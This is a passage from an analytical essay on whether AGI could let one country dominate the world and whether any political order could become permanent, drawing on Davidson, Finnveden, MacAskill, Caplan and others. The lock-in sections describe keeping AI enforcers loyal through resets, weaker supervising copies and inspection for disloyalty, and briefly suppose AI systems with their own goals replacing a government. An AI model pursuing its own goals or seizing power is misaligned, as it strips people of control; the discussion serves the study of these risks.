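| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98% |

The follower is on the same path, 50 years behind, and would reach an output of 2 in year 50. The lead stays at 50 years, but as growth speeds up, it amounts to a larger and larger gap in output. In Davidson's own example, a country with a 50% larger economy is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is worth seven doublings, which makes the leader's economy 128 times the size of the follower's.

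### Trade and foreign suppliers

The model treats each country as a closed economy, but countries trade, and a trading bloc can grow like one large economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the other countries traded among themselves and all had the same AI, their 75% would outgrow the American 25%. Davidson concludes that the leader must start with more than half of world output.

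He thinks AI could get a country past that mark. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, as it led the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between the two would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of the total. The same relative rise would take China from about 20% to 67%.

Britain's rise is not a very strong precedent, because it took 400 years, began from a tiny base, and never brought Britain anywhere near half of world output. An alliance, however, could start with a majority of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5%, so they would fall short of half without Canada's 2%.

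No country can make everything it needs, either. Advanced chips depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make them alone. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output by two-thirds. If the United States started with more than half of world output, it would still have more than half and could outgrow the rest. Knowing this, it could demand a trade deal that preserved its lead, or cut its ties gradually.

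The earlier the break happens, the longer it would delay the leader. In the formula, the time left before output explodes is 1/(*kY*), so cutting output by two-thirds triples the wait. If 50 years remain, the break adds 100 years. If two months remain, it adds four months. A leader therefore has little reason to break with its suppliers until growth is extremely fast, which gives the suppliers time to prepare. Davidson has also pointed out that ASML could demand a large share of the profits, because it could wait a few months and deal with the runner-up instead.

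### Would rivals copy the technology?

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to his argument. The leader has to invent new technology, which is hard, while followers can adopt what already exists. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the 20th century by doing this. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they pay for, and engineers can take apart a chip or a robot to learn how it works.

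Companies in the leading country would have good reasons to help other countries. After AGI, the United States might have plenty of AI labour, but most of the world's factories and workers would still be elsewhere. American AI systems might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German owners might keep most of the gains.

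To prevent this, the government would have to ban sales that make the country richer, in return for a larger share of a smaller world economy. Davidson doubts the United States is coordinated enough to do it, and thinks shutting out other democracies would offend many Americans. He suggests two exceptions. A small group might seize power and run the government with obedient AI systems, or the United States and its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries. He thinks the second is the most likely way for any of this to happen.

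Some readers of his essay expect copying to become too slow to matter. One argued that spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If AI makes research 100 times faster, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress, and a product is obsolete by the time a rival understands it. Secrets would also be harder to steal when no human knows them.

Davidson answered that other countries would have AI too, either their own or the leader's, so copying would also speed up. He accepted that a country using AI six months behind the frontier might be badly outmatched during a very fast intelligence explosion. But he expected others to catch up in AI once the explosion ended. The outcome would then depend on whether the leader already owned most of the world's useful robots and factories.

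A simple calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose two countries are identical except that one is *L* months ahead, and output doubles every *D* months. The leader's output is then 2^(*L*/*D*) times the follower's, which gives it these shares of their combined output:

| Lead | Output doubles every year | Every three months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 54% | 67% | 89% |
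| 6 months | 59% | 80% | 98% |
| 9 months | 63% | 89% | 99.8% |

The leader's share climbs towards 100% if its lead stays at about six months while growth speeds up. But if copying speeds up as much as everything else, the lead shrinks along with the doubling time, and the leader's share hardly changes.

A single company could control copying better than a country can, because it would be better coordinated. Davidson imagines a company with a nine-month monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of robots and other physical capital. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month, since nine doublings make $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, which would mean almost nine years. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because the company's AI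 would have improved a great deal by then. He still thinks a company is unlikely to succeed, partly because its government would have strong reasons to intervene.

### How far behind the followers are

Measurements of today's AI models give some idea of the lead, but not of how fast economies will grow after AGI. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index of AI ability. By that index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Epoch AI also found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

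The gap in ability did not shrink with the gap in time. The four-month lag amounted to 8 points on the index. The frontier rose by about 28 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or 0.9 a month, so a seven-month lag amounted to about 6 points. The comparison is rough because one lag is for Chinese models and the other for open-weight ones. It fits the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's remark in *On Kimi K3* that the gap was fewer months than before "but the months are denser now". It is also roughly what Davidson's side would predict, with followers copying faster as the leaders speed up.

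When the Beijing company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, some people concluded that China had closed the AI gap with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Mowshowitz estimated the gap at no less than four months, and probably six.

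Government testers also found a gap. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, placed the model significantly below the frontier at cyber tasks. Earlier in the year, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. On cyber tasks alone, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of recent open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

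The gap can look smaller when measured by test scores. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) cites a Stanford report that put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. This figure doesn't contradict the others, because a difference of a few per cent can still represent months of work. The lag in months is more useful for judging who might dominate, because it can be used directly in the calculation above.

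Countries that trail in AI don't need the best models to do most of the work that customers will pay for. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026) describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek had seven models build the same website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99, Kimi K3 cost $11.91, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max cost $4.08. The American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models that run on local servers. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. So it is hard to see how one country could keep AI of roughly today's quality to itself.

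An intelligence explosion would depend on the best models, though, and especially on how well they do AI research. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, so a developer that kept its strongest system for its own researchers could be further ahead than they indicate.

### What export controls have achieved

The United States is already trying to slow the spread of AI. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. It applies above roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100s, a powerful AI chip. OpenAI and Anthropic are also blocking distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation.

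Both measures seem to be working to some extent. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. It also reports that the best American model scores 65 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis and the best Chinese model scores 47, though part of that difference comes from a recent change in how the index works.

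Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's main constraint is its supply of advanced chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that power is of limited use without chips. If she is right, chip controls will slow China more than secrecy about methods will, and China won't be able to build the next model just by copying a published one.

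The controls also have the gaps Davidson describes. According to The Business Times, Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe. It turned to models from Google and Meta as OpenAI and Anthropic made distillation harder. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 owes its performance to distillation. Z.AI says that a new design lets its latest model match others three or four times its size. To stop copying, a government and its allies would have to control every competing company that sells a model worth copying.

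So far, a large effort against one rival in one technology may have added a few months to the lead. By the table above, a nine-month lead would leave the follower with more than a third of the two countries' output if economies doubled every year, but with almost nothing if they doubled every month. The evidence from 2026 makes it unlikely that one country will have advanced AI to itself for years, but it doesn't show that a lead of a few months would be harmless.

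### Keeping the coalition together and the lead permanent

Members of a coalition that could outgrow everyone else might prefer not to, for fear that some of them would later be left behind in the same way. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. Any 51 could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on.

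Some coalitions would be safe, however, if everyone looked far enough ahead. Two equal members can't outgrow each other, because neither has more than half. Three are not safe, because two can exclude the third. Four are safe, because any three who excluded the fourth would then be in danger. Groups of 8, 16, 32 and 64 are likewise safe, so 64 of the 100 could exclude the other 36 without fearing the next round. Real countries differ in size and can't see that far ahead, but fear of the precedent might still lead to a bigger coalition rather than prevent one from forming.

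Davidson offers other reasons why the precedent might not matter. Coalition members might share an ideology such as democracy, or use AI to make binding promises not to split. They might also accept the risk of a split, as people who stage coups do. If the leader is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

The leader's advantage also may not last. Once it reaches the limits of technology, its growth will slow and others will catch up. Davidson thinks it could avoid this by seizing resources in space while still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would dominate economically.

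Space might not increase the leader's share. A country with 60% of world output might be able to take only 60% of the new energy, especially if others realised what was at stake. If arriving first gave a large enough advantage, it might take over 90%. Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent, provided the leader could hold on to what it took. A country with 90% of world output at the time of the division would then keep 90% of the solar system's energy after losing its technological lead.

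### Would better AI win wars?

The best technology has often not been enough to win. The American economy was nearly 1,200 times the size of Afghanistan's, and the United States spent about $2.3 trillion on the war there, yet it withdrew in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. Critics of the race for AI dominance point out that governments commit only part of their strength to most wars, and that political resolve often decides the result. Even at the height of its power in the 1990s, the United States couldn't stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons.

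These cases are good evidence that a moderate lead in AI would not let one country run the world. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence. The United States gave up in Afghanistan because winning would have taken more money and lives than its leaders and voters would accept. If a country could use AI to disarm an opponent cheaply and without bloodshed, it would need much less political will.

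Nuclear weapons are a more serious obstacle to dominance. A fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Economic growth alone would not change that, since the leader would also need a way to destroy or intercept nearly all of an opponent's weapons. Davidson conceded that his essay had overlooked this, but replied that such a large economic lead would also bring a large technological lead, which would probably provide a way at some point. A reader suggested that most of the leading country's industry might by then be in space, so a nuclear attack would hardly matter. They may be right, but their answer makes the economic argument depend on a military breakthrough,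 and nuclear powers that saw the breakthrough coming would have a strong incentive to act first.

Much of this remains guesswork. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, notes that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has been studied less rigorously than the technology itself. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a 2025 report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, therefore uses eight scenarios. Geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In "The New '90s", centralised development of AGI strengthens the United States and other countries fall behind. In "Cold War 2", development is decentralised and strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction.

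None of these three scenarios involves a world government. "The New '90s" would make the United States a hegemon, but it was also a hegemon in the original 1990s, and much remained outside its control. The situation in late 2026 most resembles the beginning of "Cold War 2", because Chinese developers are a few months behind and capable models are free to download. A fast enough intelligence explosion could still turn that lead into a much larger advantage.

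## Could either order become permanent?

A country that used AI to dominate the world would still have to stay in control, and every past empire has eventually lost its position. In a world of many powers, borders have also kept changing because of conquest and new weapons. For either order to become permanent, something would have to stop the processes that have ended regimes so far.

### What has ended regimes so far

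Totalitarian states have usually fallen to war, resistance or a failed succession, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman list similar causes of collapse for states in general.

Foreign attack is the most obvious reason political orders end. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed it, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell to the Allies after 12 years. Foreigners can also change a country without invading it. Japan had almost given up guns while it was isolated, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

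Rulers also die, and their successors may want something different. In extracts from a book chapter posted on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy after Mao's. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in both countries. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg that found the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. The two claims are compatible because Stalin and Mao died in office, while Sandberg's figure suggests that most dictators lose power before old age would end their rule.

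New technology can undermine a regime's values as well as its defences. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. The last cause on the list is revolt, which can succeed because soldiers join the rebels or stand aside, or because the rebels defeat an army that stays loyal.

Karnofsky adds in *Weak point in "most important century"* that rulers have never been able to monitor everything in their societies, and that droughts and shortages have upset many plans. Most elected governments today don't want to freeze society anyway, since they see their job as improving it.

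### How AGI could remove these causes

Finnveden and colleagues use "lock-in" for an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. Human extinction is one example. A locked-in society could still change in ways its founders had allowed for. For instance, it might be immune to coups and invasions but still hold free elections forever.

They argue that AGI would make extreme lock-in possible, partly because it would help an institution preserve its original purpose. A written constitution leaves gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds, such as digital copies of human brains or AI systems that had discussed thousands of hard cases with the founders. When a new question came up, the institution could start up one of these minds and ask it.

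Digital storage can also be almost perfectly reliable. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being corrupted before the next check, and the institution always restores the version held by most copies. With three copies, the chance of restoring the wrong version is about 1 in 3,400, and with five it is about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the errors are independent, so the copies would have to be far enough apart that no earthquake or meteor could destroy most of them at once.

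Accurate storage doesn't guarantee that an AI system's goals stay stable, because the system has to keep learning to run anything, and what it learns might change them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could restart the original version for important decisions. It could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders and have them debate the answer. A researcher AI might spend months on a problem, supervised by copies that knew much less about it and had to approve each new idea. The institution could also reset its systems often and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

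Voting among copies removes random changes, but it doesn't help if every copy changes its mind for the same reason, such as a very persuasive argument. An institution that feared this could forbid the argument, or stop all philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that some of these methods would be seriously unethical if the AI systems had interests of their own.

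Loyal AI systems could also do the work of soldiers, police and officials, so that nobody's defection would bring down the government. The remaining danger would come from people outside the government, and AI could watch them. In 2022, renting eight A100 chips, which together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, an AI guard watching one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, it would cost less than $900. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that a dictatorship might not need surveillance if it could design future citizens to approve of it.

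All this concerns threats from inside. Finnveden and colleagues deal with threats from outside by assuming an institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance". Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to remove competition between societies than any other source of change, because governments with total control at home could still attack each other.

### Possible, but how likely?

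Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's claim is mostly about what will be technologically feasible. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution, and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. Like MacAskill and Hadshar, they assume that alignment is achievable.

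The chance that anyone builds a permanent institution is lower than the chance that one is feasible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance that one is feasible, a 30% chance that somebody is then in a position to build it, and a 40% chance that they choose to. The chance that it gets built is then about 7%.

Some people would probably want a permanent order. Some authoritarian leaders have hoped to control the distant future, and many other people would like a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. AGI might also bring centuries' worth of wars and inventions within a few years, so even leaders who wanted only to stay in power for their own lifetimes might need institutions far more stable than any today. But Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build something they could not later change themselves.

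They also give a more general reason to expect lock-in eventually. If the world has even a small fixed chance each year of entering a permanent condition, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time, as with a world government that can never dissolve. Karnofsky similarly argues that a society opposed to lock-in has to keep opposing it, while a few years under a government that favours it might be enough to bring it about.

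The chance of lock-in per year might fall as people get better at preventing it, and the total probability could then stay well below 100%. But a society that had made lock-in permanently unlikely would already have locked in at least one rule. The argument also doesn't help predict how many powers there will be, since a permanent world government and a permanent division of the stars among separate powers would both count as lock-in.

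### A government with no neighbours

Caplan wrote about totalitarianism before most of this work on AGI, and his argument for worrying about a world government is political. Totalitarian regimes have been short-lived, and he asks whether that was inherent or just luck. In the Econlib extracts, he answers that a regime that wants to last must raise successors who believe in it. But if it has free neighbours, it must also let those successors learn from abroad, or it will fall dangerously far behind. What they see there may destroy their faith in the regime. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost confidence in their system partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier.

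A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because its future leaders would have no foreign country to compare it with and it could let its technology stagnate without risking invasion. Caplan therefore thinks the main political danger is movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession.

Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2008, estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. The evidence for any such figure is thin. It comes from a handful of regimes that all had foreign rivals, so nobody has observed how a totalitarian regime fares without them.

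AGI might weaken the link Caplan draws between lasting totalitarianism and world government. A state run by AI systems that never needed replacing would not have to send young officials abroad to learn, and could perhaps keep up with free countries indefinitely. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could make digital copies of himself and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with them. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. A few such states could exist in a world of many powers.

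### Lock-in escape velocity

A government wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes world leaders who can initially expect to hold power for only ten years. They use those ten years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. If they can keep doing this, they have reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return might therefore come long before anyone could build a permanent institution.

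Whether this works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If *r*₁ is the risk in the first term, *r*₂ the risk in the second and so on, the chance of never losing power is

*P* = (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)…

Suppose an order has a 20% risk of ending in its first period. If the risk halves every period, its chance of lasting forever is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which comes to about 65%. If the risk stays at 20% every period, that chance is zero.

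| Risk of losing power | Still in power after 10 terms | After 1,000 terms | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every term | 11% | practically 0% | 0% |
| 20%, 10%, 6.7%, 5%… (20% divided by the number of the term) | 54% | 22% | 0% |
| 20%, 10%, 5%, 2.5%… (halving every term) | 65% | 65% | 65% |

A government has a chance of lasting forever only if its risks of losing power, added up over all future terms, come to a finite total. In the middle row, the risk falls towards zero but the total is still infinite, so the government eventually loses power. When the total is finite, most of the danger comes early. In the bottom row, a government that gets through its first four terms has about a 98% chance of never losing power.

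For most purposes, a million years is permanent, and a government could more easily last that long if its terms got longer, as they do in MacAskill's example. Seventeen terms that start at ten years and double each time add up to about 1.3 million years. A government with a constant 5% risk of falling in each term would have a 42% chance of lasting that long, while one with a 20% risk would have a 2% chance.

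Some risks may be impossible to reduce below a certain level. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. At that rate, civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years. They think AI systems would be much less vulnerable to these disasters than people. Large asteroids and volcanic eruptions are dangerous mainly because dust blocks the sun and crops fail, and a civilisation of machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

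A single design mistake could also affect all the terms, which the example treats as separate risks. If the government's AI systems had a 30% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would eventually bring the government down, its chance of lasting for ever would be at most 70%, however well it did in its first few centuries.

### Would a world government decay?

Hanson doubts that a world government would stay healthy, even without rivals or rebels. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he compares systems that keep improving with systems that decay. Life on Earth has kept producing new species, while individual organisms age and die. Industries with many competing firms keep innovating, while those with very few innovate much less. Large computer programs become harder to change as programmers add features, because once-separate parts come to depend on each other. Eventually somebody throws the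 program away and writes a new one. Hanson thinks legal systems also get more tangled over time, and he asks whether a world government would be more like a competitive industry or an ageing program.

This kind of decay might not end a world government. *The mortality of companies*, a study that Hanson cites, found that publicly traded companies have about the same risk of disappearing at any age, and that half disappear within about ten years. Most disappear through mergers and acquisitions. Hanson points out that older companies do grow more slowly. But no competitor could buy a slow world government, and no outsider could create a replacement, so it might keep getting worse and still survive.

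States offer a closer comparison. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) studied 324 states from before 1800 using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how the risk of death changes with age. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about 200 years after its formation and then levelled off. The website Resilience reports that the researchers got similar results from a separate database of 291 political units. They suggest several possible reasons, including environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity, and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, said in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and other outside shocks are often just triggers, whose effect depends on conditions inside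 a society.

If so, eliminating foreign enemies would not be enough to make a state permanent. The result is also the opposite of what escape velocity requires, which is that the risk falls as a regime gets older. Samuel Arbesman's earlier study of 42 ancient empires found a constant risk, which would also rule out permanence.

But these findings are about how often states changed, and not all of the changes were collapses. In the main database, which Kemp built and describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), the end of a state might be a total collapse, a coup that brought in a new Chinese dynasty, or a change in the form of government, as when Rome went from republic to empire. Some of these changes left most of society as it was. According to Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), the team left out recent states partly because many still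 exist and partly because modern states behave differently.

A computer model of states in Europe, Asia and Africa gives some idea of what happens to a state with few rivals. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, about 30% of the simulated states collapse from within, after their elites outgrow the opportunities for them, and growing neighbours annex the rest. Few neighbours are strong enough to invade a very large state, yet all the largest empires in the model collapse anyway. However, the model assumes that every farming state has this internal weakness, so we can't use it to judge whether a state without the weakness would last.

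An AI-run government might be such a state. Elites compete for positions and officials take bribes because they have ambitions of their own, and properly aligned AI systems would do neither. Resetting these systems to an earlier version would also undo the small changes that Hanson worries will build up. But such a government would find it hard to adapt. Finnveden and colleagues think stability on Earth could last millions of years under complete stagnation. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against a world government that wants to keep growing and inventing than against one that only wants to stay in power.

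### No institution has ever been that dominant

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein object to an earlier step in the case for lock-in, the assumption that a single institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. They point out that no such institution has ever existed. Whether lock-in happens then depends mainly on how one could arise, which the technical argument doesn't cover.

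Goldstein and Salib don't see an obvious path to permanent control if liberal democracies develop AGI. Elections, separation of powers and individual rights exist to stop anyone from gaining that much power, and groups who benefit from these protections have little reason to give them up. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that rivals might agree on a compromise and have AI systems enforce it permanently. Goldstein and Salib reply that people already have contracts, laws and elections, which bind them to different degrees and for different lengths of time, and that it's unclear why they would prefer a deal nobody could revise. AI systems might also have goals of their own, in which case a ruler who relied on them would have to bargain with them.

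The lack of a precedent is a good reason to lower the probability of lock-in, but not to dismiss it. AGI has no precedent either, and an intelligence explosion might give one country or coalition the necessary lead without anybody agreeing to it. Checks and balances inside a democracy would not prevent this. America could become far stronger than every other country even if the separation of powers kept its president from ruling alone.

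AI systems with their own goals are a bigger problem for the lock-in argument, because it assumes perfectly loyal enforcers. A ruler whose AI guards wanted something in return would be in much the same position as one with a human army. But this would not necessarily save pluralism or democracy, because AI systems powerful enough to bargain with a world government might also be powerful enough to replace it and lock in their own goals.

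Goldstein and Salib's argument is most convincing about lock-in that needs broad consent. It is much weaker against a lead that one country gains quickly, and it doesn't apply to lock-in without a dominant institution.

### How many powers could be frozen in place

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a second example of lock-in, in which many independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible, with nobody in charge of the result.

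A world of many powers could become fixed only if each power were safe from both revolt and the other powers. AGI could prevent revolt inside one country just as it could across the world. MacAskill thinks that strong defence dominance could protect the powers from each other, since even a weak state could then hold its territory against a strong one. Treaties might also protect them. He suggests that two countries could build all their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty, provided that each could verify what the other had built.

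In the past, defence dominance has always been temporary. Castles and trenches protected defenders for a while, until attackers found new ways to overcome them. This might stop at technological maturity, the point at which people have made essentially every major discovery. A ruler would no longer have to fear an unexpected weapon, and if defence had the advantage at that point, it would keep it. (If attack had the advantage, it would keep that too, and a world of many powers would be in permanent danger.)

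Distance might also keep powers apart. The nearest star is just over four light years away, so a message and its reply would take more than eight years. A central government could not manage a crisis on that timescale. Finnveden and colleagues think that one civilisation could spread across many galaxies and keep the same values everywhere if each expedition carried an exact copy of them and a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. This civilisation would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, but it would hardly be a government. If several powers sent out expeditions with different values, distance would preserve the differences. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space is expected to put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach, and whoever controlled such a group would never face outside interference again.

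### Why the first division of space would last

On Earth, conquest, inheritance, revolution and new industries have repeatedly changed who owns what. In a defence-dominant future with mature technology, nobody could take a star system by force or make its resources worthless with a new invention. The owners might never die, and if they did, they could design heirs who shared their values. A country with a temporary lead when resources were divided could therefore keep its share permanently, as Davidson suggested for the solar system's energy.

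The way star systems are divided would then affect who holds most of the resources permanently. If whoever reaches a system first keeps it, the powers that are strongest when settlement begins will hold most of them. If systems are auctioned, the richest powers will. Settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies within reach. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival.

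Goldstein and Salib reply that trade would change any initial division of resources. Rockefeller and Carnegie had huge early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse worry that there might be little to trade, because two groups that each simply want as many resources as possible can't both gain from swapping them. Goldstein and Salib answer that such groups could still specialise. One might be better at designing spacecraft and the other at building computers, and both would get more out of their resources by sharing what they knew.

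Trade would be possible, but it might not change the division much. Suppose one power has 90 star systems and another has 10, and the smaller one invents a way to get 10% more out of each system. It sells the invention for two systems. The larger power now has 88 systems that produce as much as 96.8 did before, and the smaller has 12 that produce as much as 13.2 did. Both are better off, but the division has only moved from 90:10 to 88:12. At technological maturity there would be no more inventions to sell.

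Standard Oil isn't a very close parallel either, because the American government broke it up. Independent powers in different star systems would have no authority above them to break them up. MacAskill accepts that trade and gifts might move some systems from one owner to another, and claims only that the final division would depend heavily on the first. That seems right if defence dominates. But even if ownership stayed stable, a democracy that held its stars for a billion years could change its laws and values many times.

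### Would defence really dominate?

Nobody knows whether star systems would be easy to defend. MacAskill calls it plausible that they would be, Karnofsky lists it as a possibility, and Finnveden and colleagues leave the question open when they discuss encounters with aliens.

Defenders might have the advantage in a war between star systems, because an invader would have to carry everything it needed across several light years and slow down on arrival, while the defender would have the energy of a whole star and years to prepare. But if a few robots could build an industrial base there, the invader wouldn't need to bring much and would need only a foothold somewhere the defender wasn't watching.

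Destroying a settlement may be much easier than capturing it. A one-kilogram object traveling at 90% of the speed of light has as much kinetic energy as about 28 megatons of TNT, more than half the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. If it were launched from ten light years away, light from the launch would arrive about 13 months before the object did. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would shrink to about five weeks. Technology that made it easy to settle the galaxy would also make it easy to bombard those settlements. Defenders could spread out their industry or move it, which would help against a few projectiles but perhaps not against millions.

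Small powers would need an especially large advantage, because everyone else could combine against them. Suppose that conquering a power takes *k* times the resources it has for its defence. A power with a share *s* of all resources is then safe from the rest only if

1 − *s* < *ks*, or *s* > 1/(1 + *k*)

If *k* = 10, a coalition of all the other powers could defeat any power with less than about 9% of the total. If *k* = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. Distance and mistrust would make such a coalition hard to organise, but if thousands of groups owned small shares, defence would have to be overwhelmingly strong to protect them all.

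Some attacks would not involve crossing space. Among the threats to a dominant institution, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most unsure whether hackers could cause worldwide damage. Distant settlements would have a similar weakness. The spacecraft MacAskill describes would build radio telescopes to receive further instructions, and a rival might be able to send false ones. Persuasive ideas would also travel at the speed of light. A settlement could refuse to listen, but it would then give up trade and shared discoveries.

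Borders might stay fixed even without defence dominance, if each power could destroy any other that attacked it. Nuclear weapons have helped keep the great powers from fighting each other directly since 1945. But deterrence can fail through accident or misjudgement, and if the risk of failure stays the same every century, it will almost certainly fail eventually. Deterrence could last indefinitely only if that risk shrank fast enough, and the same is true of the risks to a world dictator's rule.

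Even a very strong advantage for defenders in interstellar war would come too late to protect pluralism if one power had already won on Earth. Finnveden and colleagues note that a dominant institution might have to stop people from leaving to found rival settlements. If it controlled all the early launches, the defenders' advantage would protect its own colonies. If several powers launched at about the same time, that advantage would help keep them independent of each other.

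## Why many powers find it hard to choose their shared future

Several powers could keep their independence for a very long time and still end up in a world that none of them wanted. Each has to match whatever makes its rivals stronger, and over many generations this can change how people live and even what they care about. This would be an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense.

### What counts as an evolutionary future

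Assadi calls a future shaped by competition "evolutionary" only if it differs greatly and lastingly from the one the dominant actors would have chosen if they could have set the world's course before the competition began.

Companies compete for customers and politicians for votes under rules that somebody set up for a purpose. A world that decided to keep such contests would still be choosing its future. It would also be choosing if its main powers settled on a compromise that was no power's first choice, as long as they would all have accepted it at the start. Many extinction risks also come from failures to cooperate, but Assadi reserves the term for futures in which civilisation survives.

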